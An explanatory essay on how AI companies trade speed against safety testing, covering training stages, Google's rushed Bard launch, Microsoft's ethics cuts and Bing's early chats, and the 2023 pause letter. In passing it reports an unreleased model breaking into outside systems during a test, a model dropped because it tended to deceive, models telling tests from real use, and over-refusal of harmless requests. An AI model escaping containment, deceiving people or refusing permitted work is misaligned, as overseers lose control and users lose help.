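# Speed versus caution in AI product releases, and how companies and the press describe the choice

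## What speed and caution mean when a company releases an AI model

Every company that builds AI models has to decide when a new model is ready to release. Releasing it soon brings in users, revenue and reports of faults from real use, while further testing may catch a dangerous fault but may also lose customers to a rival. The argument over this choice became loud and public after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use through a web page. In that argument, "speed" and "caution" are loose terms for many smaller decisions about data, chips, staff and tests, and a company can be careful about some of these and hasty about others.

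Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video, sound or computer code on request. Programmers build a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and train it on examples rather than writing rules for its answers. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to bring the next output closer. After billions or trillions of examples, the network, now called a model, can write a plausible letter or a working program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. The report also warns that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably and that nobody understands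 the inner workings of these models well. Developers therefore learn what a new model can do, including what harm it can do, largely by testing it.

### From pretraining to general release

Staff first collect text and images from across the internet, clean them and remove duplicates. A careful company also filters out private details and material containing dangerous knowledge, which takes labour that a hurried one can save. Then comes pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns from that data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company has fairly little safety work to cut during pretraining, but the money spent adds pressure to every later stage. The finished model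 earns nothing until release, and it loses value each time a rival brings out something better.

Further training makes this raw model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. A cautious company runs more rounds, while one in a hurry can stop earlier or accept a lower specification.

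Caution also means watching the model while it trains. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had got into outside computer systems during a test, OpenAI estimated that continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Even if the company monitored everything, that would be about a sixth of its total computing power (20 units out of 120), not the fifth of a cluster that eWeek went on to describe. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company on the "great cost" and "substantial engineering work" involved, though work on customer products continued throughout.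 Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small next to a development budget in the hundreds of millions, and the delay probably hurt OpenAI more than the expense.

Further training also determines how readily a model refuses requests. If a company trains its model to turn down requests for help with weapons or hacking, the model will usually also turn down some harmless requests that resemble them, such as a chemistry student's question or an engineer's request for help checking her own network. Users notice a refusal at once, but nobody notices the harm it prevented, so a hurried company can please its users on launch day by training its model to refuse less. Gains in safety can also come with losses in accuracy, as in recent research cited by Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026),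 a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

Safety testing proper comes next, though it overlaps with training. Testers check whether the model gives real help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it deceives people or ignores instructions. Some testers, known as red-teamers, try to make it misbehave. This work takes weeks or months, computing time, and specialists who are hard to find. It is the easiest stage to shorten, because customers never see it. A company can cut months of testing to weeks or days, as some did in 2025. It can also bring in fewer outsiders, test an early version and release a later one, or publish the system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, some weeks after launch.

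Many frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a written safety framework that sets out which safeguards a model needs given its abilities. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most of the commitments in them are voluntary. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the decision. OpenAI promised not to release a model with abilities above a "High" threshold until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, but the leaders who judged what was sufficient were also responsible for revenue. By August 2026 OpenAI regarded the framework as out of date and was rewriting it.

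Certainty about how a model will behave does not grow in proportion to the amount of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict what happens in use, and that models have become better at telling a test from real use. These problems are the best argument for iterative deployment, the view that releasing models early and in steps is itself a safety method because real use reveals problems. The obvious way to act on this view is a limited release, first to a company's own staff and then perhaps to a few chosen customers.

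*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a case. A few people inside the company were using a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that none of the existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment. The case does support releasing in steps, but it gives much less support to releasing early to everybody, because a small group of staff was enough to find the failures, and a hurried company is likely to skip or rush this limited internal use.

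General release opens the model to the public, through an app or through a connection that other companies' software can use. A careful company keeps paying for monitoring and for staff who investigate complaints. As long as it keeps the model on its own computers, it can also restrict or withdraw it. A company that publishes the model's weights, the learned connection strengths, for anyone to download cannot take them back, so a hasty release is riskier. A company can also decide against a release very late. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its annual conference, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. The model strayed too often from its instructions and tended to deceive. OpenAI presented a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead.

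### How the stakes grew

In 2022, few people outside the industry would have cared how quickly or cautiously companies released AI models. Fortune's *ChatGPT fastest growing app in history could revolutionize trading* (2023) reported that ChatGPT reached one million users in as little as five days. It had 57 million by the end of December, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years. The UBS estimate drew on web-traffic data showing about 13 million visitors a day, more than double the December level, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023).

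OpenAI's later counts are weekly, a stricter measure, and rose from 100 million in November 2023 to more than 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. Paid users, including business seats, now number more than 100 million. The 1.2 billion and paid-user figures both appear in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI had wanted a billion users by the end of 2025 but reached that number only in July 2026, a delay that Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* attributes to competition from Google and from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Executives know that a lead of this size can shrink within months.

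Investors put more money into generative AI companies after the number of users grew. The table shows worldwide private investment in these companies. The 2025 figure comes from the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the earlier figures come from Stanford HAI's *Economy*, the corresponding chapter of the previous edition.

| Year | Private investment in generative AI | How the figure arises |
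|---|---|---|
| 2022 | just under $4 billion | calculated: 2024 was over 8.5 times higher |
| 2023 | about $28.6 billion | calculated: 2024 was 18.7% higher |
| 2024 | $33.9 billion | published in the previous edition |
| 2025 | $170.9 billion | published in the 2026 edition |

The last two rows do not fit together well, because the 2026 edition gives the growth from 2024 to 2025 as "over 200%", but a rise from $33.9 billion to $170.9 billion would be about 400%. Stanford's data supplier has probably revised the 2024 figure upwards, to something below $57 billion. Either way, the total rose more than fortyfold in three years. A few deals make up much of the money. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025 equals nearly a quarter of that year's sum. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), which republishes the figures, the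 series excludes listed companies and whatever firms spend on their own research and data centres, so most of what Google, Microsoft and Meta have put into AI is missing.

### One launch, two frames

With so many users and so much money involved, reporters cover a model launch as major news, and they have to choose what the story is about. Communication scholars call the result of that choice a frame. In the usual definition, from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), a writer or speaker frames a subject by picking out certain parts of it and making those parts "more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or easy to remember. The selection promotes a particular way of defining the problem, explaining its cause, judging those involved or recommending a remedy. A single text need not do all four.

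Entman illustrates how strong the effect can be with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when they described the same outcome as 400 people dying.

In a hypothetical example, a company called Fernhill releases a model to all its users after six weeks of testing, compared with six months for its previous model. A rival, Quayside, released a similar model nine days earlier, and Fernhill's model scores higher on a standard coding test. One outside tester had asked for more time. Fernhill will publish the system card a month after the release.

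Two reporters could describe the same release differently without writing anything false. One who sees a race might write that Fernhill hit back at Quayside on Tuesday with a model that beats its rival's at coding, that Fernhill's engineers released it in six weeks when the last one took six months, and that Quayside will now be under pressure to respond. One who sees recklessness might write that Fernhill released its most powerful model to the public after about a quarter of the usual safety testing, over a tester's objections, and without publishing any account of the risks.

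| | Race | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Fernhill was falling behind | the public is using a poorly tested product |
| Cause | Quayside's launch | a decision by Fernhill's managers |
| Judgement | bold, energetic | careless |
| Remedy | release faster still | delay, or a law that requires tests |

Both stories mention the six weeks, one as proof of energy and the other as proof of neglect. The reporters differ more in what they leave out. The reporter who describes a race leaves out the tester, and the other never mentions Quayside, so her readers cannot see why a sensible manager might have hurried. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a text includes, and that reporters could follow every rule of objectivity and still produce a one-sided frame. He also thought readers may not adopt a text's frame, because they bring their own beliefs to it. Companies try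 to shape the framing too, and Fernhill's press office would surely prefer "iterative deployment" to either version.

### A game with two companies

The race story assumes that competitive incentives leave a company little choice, and a simple example from game theory shows when this is true. Suppose two companies each have a new model and must decide whether to test it for six months or six weeks, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below represent everything a company cares about, such as sales, market share and the cost of accidents. Each pair lists the company's own result first, then its rival's.

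| | Rival tests for six months | Rival tests for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for six months | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company tests for six weeks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is careful, a company earns 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. If the rival hurries, the company earns 1 by being careful and 2 by hurrying. Hurrying is better whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. In the debate about AI it is usually called a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safety work for fear that the others will. This can happen even if the managers are neither greedy nor foolish and sincerely wish that everyone would test for longer.

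The gain from releasing early is an assumption in the table, but there are reasons to expect it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list user data that improves the next model, AI that speeds up the building of its own successor, and the cost to customers of switching.

Now suppose that hurrying damages a company's reputation. Customers trust it less, some good researchers leave, regulators take an interest. Subtract 2 from any company that hurries:

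| | Rival tests for six months | Rival tests for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for six months | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Company tests for six weeks | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If its rival is careful, a company now gets 3 by being careful and 2 by hurrying. If its rival hurries, the company gets 1 by being careful and 0 by hurrying. Being careful is better in both cases, so two companies that each consider only their own interest will both be careful and get 3 each.

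In the original table, a company gains exactly 1 point by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so being careful is the better choice only if the loss from hurrying is above 1 point. The loss must also be likely. If outsiders find out about a rushed test with probability *p*, the company expects to lose 2*p* points, so being careful is better only when *p* is above one half. Late system cards and secret test schedules matter because they lower *p*.

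The public may blame a company for hurrying only when its rival was careful. In that case, blame reduces the payoff for hurrying alone from 4 to 2, while two companies that both hurry still get 2 each. A company then does better to be careful if its rival is careful (3 against 2) and to hurry if its rival hurries (2 against 1). The industry could settle into a stable pattern where both companies are careful or one where both hurry, depending on what each expects the other to do.

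A single round leaves out the fact that real companies release AI models repeatedly and can respond to each other's moves. Economists have built fuller economic models, but the main unknown is the size of the penalty subtracted for rushing. The choices AI companies have made since 2022, starting with Google's and Microsoft's responses to ChatGPT, offer some evidence on whether anyone imposes a penalty that large on a company that rushes.

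## Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

ChatGPT caught Google by surprise, although Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind it, in 2017. Google also had its own chatbots, but outsiders had little access to them. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google began to shorten its safety reviews, while Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, was building the same technology into its search engine, Bing. Staff at both companies talked to reporters and passed them documents and recordings, so the change can be traced almost month by month.

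### Why large companies had held back

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Trolls soon prompted it to call for a race war and to suggest that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Tay made other companies nervous too, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post article from January 2023 republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

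Before ChatGPT, Google gave the public little access to its chatbots. In January 2020 it described Meena, which it considered better at open conversation than any existing chatbot, but it declined to release even a demonstration, citing safety and bias. In August 2022 it released a later model, LaMDA, but only as a limited version in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google may have been about to widen access anyway, since Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned a full release for the end of 2022.

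Meta, Facebook's parent company, released more and had mixed results. In November 2022 it withdrew Galactica, a model for summarising scientific research, after three days of complaints that its summaries were inaccurate and sometimes biased. ChatGPT, which also makes factual errors, came out later that month and stayed online. Three months before ChatGPT, Meta had released BlenderBot, a general chatbot that few people found interesting. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," said Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. He blamed excessive care over content, such as steering conversations away from religion.

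LeCun had a point, since ChatGPT would discuss religion and even compare God to a flyswatter on request. But BlenderBot had produced racist comments within weeks of its release, so Meta's safeguards cannot have been very strict. Mark Riedl, a machine-learning expert at Georgia Tech, gave the Post a different reason for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had spent two years collecting people's ratings of its models' answers and training on them, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. BlenderBot may have been dull because Meta made it too cautious, or because it was a worse chatbot.

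The public also seemed to judge small companies more gently. One Google employee told the Post that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies and could "get away with this for now". The Axios article *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* similarly argued that smaller firms had much less money and reputation to lose. It said many observers believed that Google and Meta had tools as good as ChatGPT and were hiding them for fear of offence or liability.

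At a Google company meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether holding back LaMDA had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report cited by Entrepreneur.

### Google's code red

That same month Google's leaders declared a "code red", a company-wide alarm. On 22 December SiliconANGLE, citing The New York Times, reported the concern that people might start asking ChatGPT the questions they had been typing into Google (*Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot*, 2022). In public, executives still urged patience. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, told a conference that the technology carried an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, *Google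 SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, 2022).

On 20 January 2023, The New York Times reported more details, which Ars Technica summarised in *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* (2023). Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, had held emergency meetings with executives about a threat to Google's $149 billion search business. Google hoped to show more than 20 new products that year, along with a version of its search engine that had chatbot features. It had introduced fast-track product reviews and might "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. The Post reported that the proposed quicker route, called a "green lane", would shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms.

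Reviews can be sped up without being weakened, but *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, suggests that Google lowered its standards as well as speeding up reviews. The investigation drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. It also described faults in Google's old arrangements. One former employee said engineers had found it so hard to get access to Google's best models that they tried out ideas on other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" coming from the code red.

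Google scores products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for the public. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group that checks products against the company's AI principles and told it that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety still required a score of 100%. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said a product might not have to reach 99%, and "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculates the scores. If they are similar to pass rates, lowering the requirement from 99% to 80 or 85% would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures.

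Many products could skip the review process that the green lane shortened. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, customer deals and releases at Google Cloud, and sensitive areas such as children and biometrics. In January, when Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs, the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its principles.

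Employees also said Google's leaders had concluded that the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". That label became important in March 2023, when Google was preparing to release its chatbot, Bard, to the public. Staff who tried Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and one said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. In February an employee had posted a plea not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the post. Bloomberg did not report whether Google fixed the dangerous answers before the release.

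Members of Gennai's team then submitted a risk evaluation that found Bard could cause harm and was not ready. According to The New York Times, they recommended blocking the release, and Gennai removed that recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the evaluation. Gennai disputed these accounts, telling the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and listed further risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had "added to the list of potential risks" and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

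The accounts agree that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready, and Gennai did not deny removing their advice. The main question is whether the senior leaders knew about that advice when they decided to launch. They could have read a longer list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it wanted to stop the launch. Gennai's explanation is also worrying, because it means the reviewers lost their chance to object once the product was called an experiment. However, some people at Google believed that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and a limited launch with disclaimers is a cautious way to release a faulty product.

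### Bard's error and Alphabet's shares

Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. In a promotional video, Bard was asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of its answers wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, which the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took in 2004. Reuters was the first to point out the mistake, and on Wednesday 8 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value, as Coulter and Bensinger reported for Reuters in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

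Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, a figure that many accounts repeat, but closed down 7.68%, according to Zee Business' *How Bards goof up cost Google over $100 billion in market value* (2023). A $100 billion loss at 7.68% implies that Alphabet was worth about $1.3 trillion that morning, which is roughly right, so the dollar figure is consistent with the closing price.

It is less clear why investors sold Google's shares. On the same Wednesday, Google held an event that gave no details about how or when it would put Bard into its search engine, while Microsoft had already released a version of Bing with a chatbot. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said Google had "fallen asleep" on bringing the technology to search, then rushed so much to catch up that it put a wrong answer in its own demonstration. If he was right, part of the $100 billion fall in Google's market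 value was a penalty for being late, which would have pushed Google to hurry more. Investors did not simply switch to Microsoft, whose shares rose about 3% during the day but closed 0.31% lower, according to PhoneArena's *Google's Bard AI chatbot makes incredible $100 billion blunder*.

Microsoft's demonstration also had errors. Fortune (2023) reported CNN's finding that Bing had attributed answers to sources that did not contain the information. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company expected mistakes during the preview period and needed feedback to improve. Microsoft suffered nothing like Alphabet's loss, and the simplest explanation is that Google had far more to lose. Bing had about 9% of the search market, and Microsoft had told investors that each further percentage point would bring in $2 billion of revenue a year. A mistake by Bing put little of Microsoft's existing business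 at risk, while a mistake by Google raised doubts about its main source of income. In the simple two-company game, both players faced the same penalty for haste, but here Microsoft risked much less by hurrying than Google did.

A Google spokesperson said that the error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process" and that the company was starting a programme of outside testers that week. Better testing of Bard would have helped, but the episode probably has more to do with rushed publicity than with the amount of safety testing, because anybody with a search engine could have checked the claim about the telescope before Google put it in an advertisement.

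### Microsoft's ethics team

Microsoft was already hurrying to release AI products before ChatGPT was public. In October 2022 a reorganisation cut its ethics and society team, which had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, then told the team that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were putting very high pressure on managers to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider. He said he did not think he would, because "the pressures remain the same", but promised that the team would not disappear. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, quoted the exchange from a recording of the meeting. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery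 told the remaining members in a call that Microsoft was closing the team.

The team's job had been to turn Microsoft's general principles on responsible AI into rules for particular products. In 2022, for example, its members tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, gave images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They proposed that Microsoft block the names of living artists and set up a marketplace for artists' work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

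Fortune wrote in March 2023 that it was easy to read the closure as "the removal of bothersome friction at a time of manic competition". Natasha Crampton, who ran Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, answered criticism of the closure on 1 May in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that closing the rest of the team had affected seven people, while nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Microsoft had moved other former members into its design and user research teams, and had invested in the team behind the service that sells OpenAI's models to business customers. She also argued that a single team in charge of ethics was never going to be enough.

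Crampton's count of 350 people, most of them working on this part time, puts the layoffs in proportion but does not show how often those people managed to delay anything. It is reasonable to want ethics specialists close to the people who build products, but the specialists now work for managers whose job is to release those products, and Montgomery had just described the pressure on those managers. The old team is not a good model either, since by its members' account it foresaw the problem with Bing Image Creator but could not get its main proposals adopted.

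Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, defended speed bluntly in a March 2023 email, which The New York Times quoted the next month. He told colleagues it would be a fatal error to worry now about things they could fix later. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new kind of technology, the company that starts first wins in the long run, sometimes by a margin of weeks. If he was right about the margin, six extra months of testing could be ruinous. His argument also depends on which mistakes a company can fix later, and the new Bing soon provided an example.

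### Bing's conversations and Microsoft's limits

Microsoft did some testing before it released the new Bing. It received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and immediately gathered a group of testers to probe its abilities and limits, Crampton told Chambers. In February 2023 it opened the chatbot to a selected group of people, but the group spanned 169 countries.

Some users held long conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and a few of these went badly. Newman reports in *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* that the chatbot accused one user of trying to "deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me" and added, "I have been a good Bing". GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, found his conversation so unsettling that he could not sleep afterwards.

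Microsoft responded with a blog post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. The company reported that 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up, but said that in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that did not match its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that very long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A few days later Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. It said that the great majority of users found their answer within 5 exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

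Many users complained about the new limits, and Microsoft soon raised them to 6 and 60 (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By the end of March the limits were 20 and 200 (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023). In under two months, Microsoft had found a serious fault, contained it with a crude rule and relaxed the rule in steps.

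### The argument for learning in public

Microsoft treated public testing as the normal way to build such a product. In its blog post about the new Bing's first week, it wrote that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". In May, when it opened Bing to more people, Microsoft (2023) called learning from "real-world testing and feedback" critical to its success. OpenAI had been making the same argument, known as iterative deployment, for its own models. According to the Post's summary, OpenAI also held that a company should first deal with some of the risks it can predict.

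Releasing a product early works as a safety method only if users find faults that testers could not have found. Bing partly meets this condition. Microsoft had not foreseen that people would use a search engine for social entertainment, and would have had difficulty learning this from paid testers. But it had known since Tay that people enjoy goading chatbots, and its testers, who had been at work for about half a year, could have asked Bing 15 questions in a row. Long chats were rare among ordinary users, which is a good reason for testers to try them deliberately.

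The company must also be able to repair the fault, and the harm done in the meantime must be small. Bing's outbursts met both conditions, because Microsoft could limit chat length for everybody at once and the outbursts had mostly upset or amused people. Bing Image Creator's imitations of artists are harder to fix, because Microsoft can block an artist's name after complaints but cannot recall the images already made. Schillace ignored this difference in his email. Some AI ethicists also objected that a hasty release could expose billions of people to false information and fake photographs before specialists had studied the risks. A small preview meets that objection much better than a general release, and Microsoft did at least begin with a preview.

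User feedback has other benefits, so the argument is hard to take purely as one about safety. Riedl thought that OpenAI's habit of releasing its models had given it an advantage over companies whose technology was just as good. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who left Google and founded the chatbot company Character.AI, said that engagement there rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback. A company that wants to learn about harm and a company that wants a better product would both release early, so an early release is weak evidence of motive. A company's response to bad feedback is better evidence, and Microsoft's quick limits count in its favour.

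### "Recalibrate" and the headlines

The day after the Times article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked Google's wording on Twitter, writing that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He added that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking" as its models grew more powerful. Altman's reading of "recalibrate" was reasonable, given what Gennai had told her colleagues about fairness scores. The case for iterative deployment also depends on a promise like his, since a company can justify being bold with weak models only if it becomes stricter with strong ones. The promise was easy to make in January 2023, when OpenAI was ahead and Google was under pressure, but in 2025 OpenAI declared its own code red.

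In an essay for the Financial Times on 23 May 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that "building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters". *Google Says AI ‘Not A Race’ As Microsoft Launches Upgrades* (PYMNTS, 2023) reported the remark alongside Microsoft's announcement, on the same day, that it would build an AI assistant into Windows 11. Pichai had declared the code red five months earlier, and the Bloomberg investigation had appeared a month earlier. The passages PYMNTS quoted from the essay emphasised how deeply the company cared but gave no evidence for his claim, such as a product that Google had delayed.

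Until February, most headlines described Google as slow or frightened. In December, Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained the company's caution, SiliconANGLE wrote that Google was "panicking", and Ars Technica contrasted a Google that "delays" with a "more nimble" OpenAI. Mollman (2023), in Fortune, attributed Microsoft's lead partly to the failure of Tay. In April, the Times headlined its article on the two companies "In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution", and Bloomberg wrote of a "rush" and "ethical lapses". By then, an open letter had asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs.

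Axios and the Post were already asking at the start of the year whether ethics would suffer, so the coverage did not divide neatly by date. But the stories typically came to give a different cause, which is one of the things Entman says a frame picks out. In the December stories ChatGPT forced Google to act, while the verb "choose" in the Times headline makes the companies' managers responsible. The later coverage was harsher partly because reporters had better evidence by April, when the risk evaluation and Schillace's email came to light. Both groups of stories were largely accurate, since Google was late with a product and careless in preparing it.

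### Reputation or ethics

Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. She told the Post that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation, not because of ethics. The risk might be worth taking once ChatGPT threatened its main business. She said the people who warned about harm had always had little power, and that "if we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

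Much of the evidence supports Gebru, though she had reason to think badly of Google. Dean gave "reputational risk" as his reason in front of the whole company. Employees told the Post that Google held back its best technology for fear of bad publicity. The "experiment" label is even stronger evidence, because it makes the public more forgiving without making the product safer. A company worried mainly about harm would have gained little from the label, except as a warning to users. In the two-company game, Google behaves exactly as Gebru describes if the gain from hurrying rises and the penalty falls, even if its values stay the same.

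Google also had other motives for holding back. Employees told Bloomberg that the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical questions in adding it to search. Some reasons were commercial but unrelated to reputation. One direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. The change of course can also be defended on ethical grounds. While no company offered a chatbot to the public, Google could prevent harm by keeping Meena private. After millions of people had ChatGPT, Google's restraint protected fewer of them, and a company that believed its own chatbot was safer might think it right to compete. Some people at Google did believe that about Bard. But this defence also excuses every later company that follows a rival, and it does not explain why Google would relax its standards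 on bias at the same time.

Gebru is therefore probably right about the main cause, which makes the earlier restraint look fragile. Fear of embarrassment kept some doubtful products from the public for several years, but it worked only while the public punished embarrassing products and no rival was making money from a similar one.

By the autumn of 2023 the financial press tended to favor fast releases. Microsoft's revenue had grown by 13% in its latest quarter and that of Azure, its cloud business, by 29%, while Google's cloud business grew by 22%, its slowest rate in over two years. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, thought that Microsoft seemed to be benefiting from releasing generative AI at once instead of waiting until faults such as invented facts were fixed, but he warned against reading too much into one quarter. The growth also came from business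 customers who bought computing and AI features through Azure, so it is weak evidence that releasing Bing's chatbot early had helped Microsoft.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, later told staff that the company would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", though it would test them extensively, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. In December 2024, Pichai told employees that Google needed to "move faster as a company", Ma reported in *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and ‘stay scrappy’* (2024).

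## The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023, while Google was preparing Bard and Microsoft was loosening its limits on Bing, the Future of Life Institute asked the whole industry to slow down in an open letter. The institute is a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 on the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most powerful model on the market. By the end of the month, the letter was news around the world.

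### Six months, or a moratorium

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

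"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and stated that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. The request did not cover releases, so OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4 and Microsoft could keep building it into Bing. Companies with weaker models could also train new ones up to GPT-4's level. A pause in training delays releases only months later, when the next models would have been ready, so it would not have affected the hurried launches of that spring even if every company had complied.

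It was also unclear which systems the request covered, as Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply above some threshold, which it did not specify.

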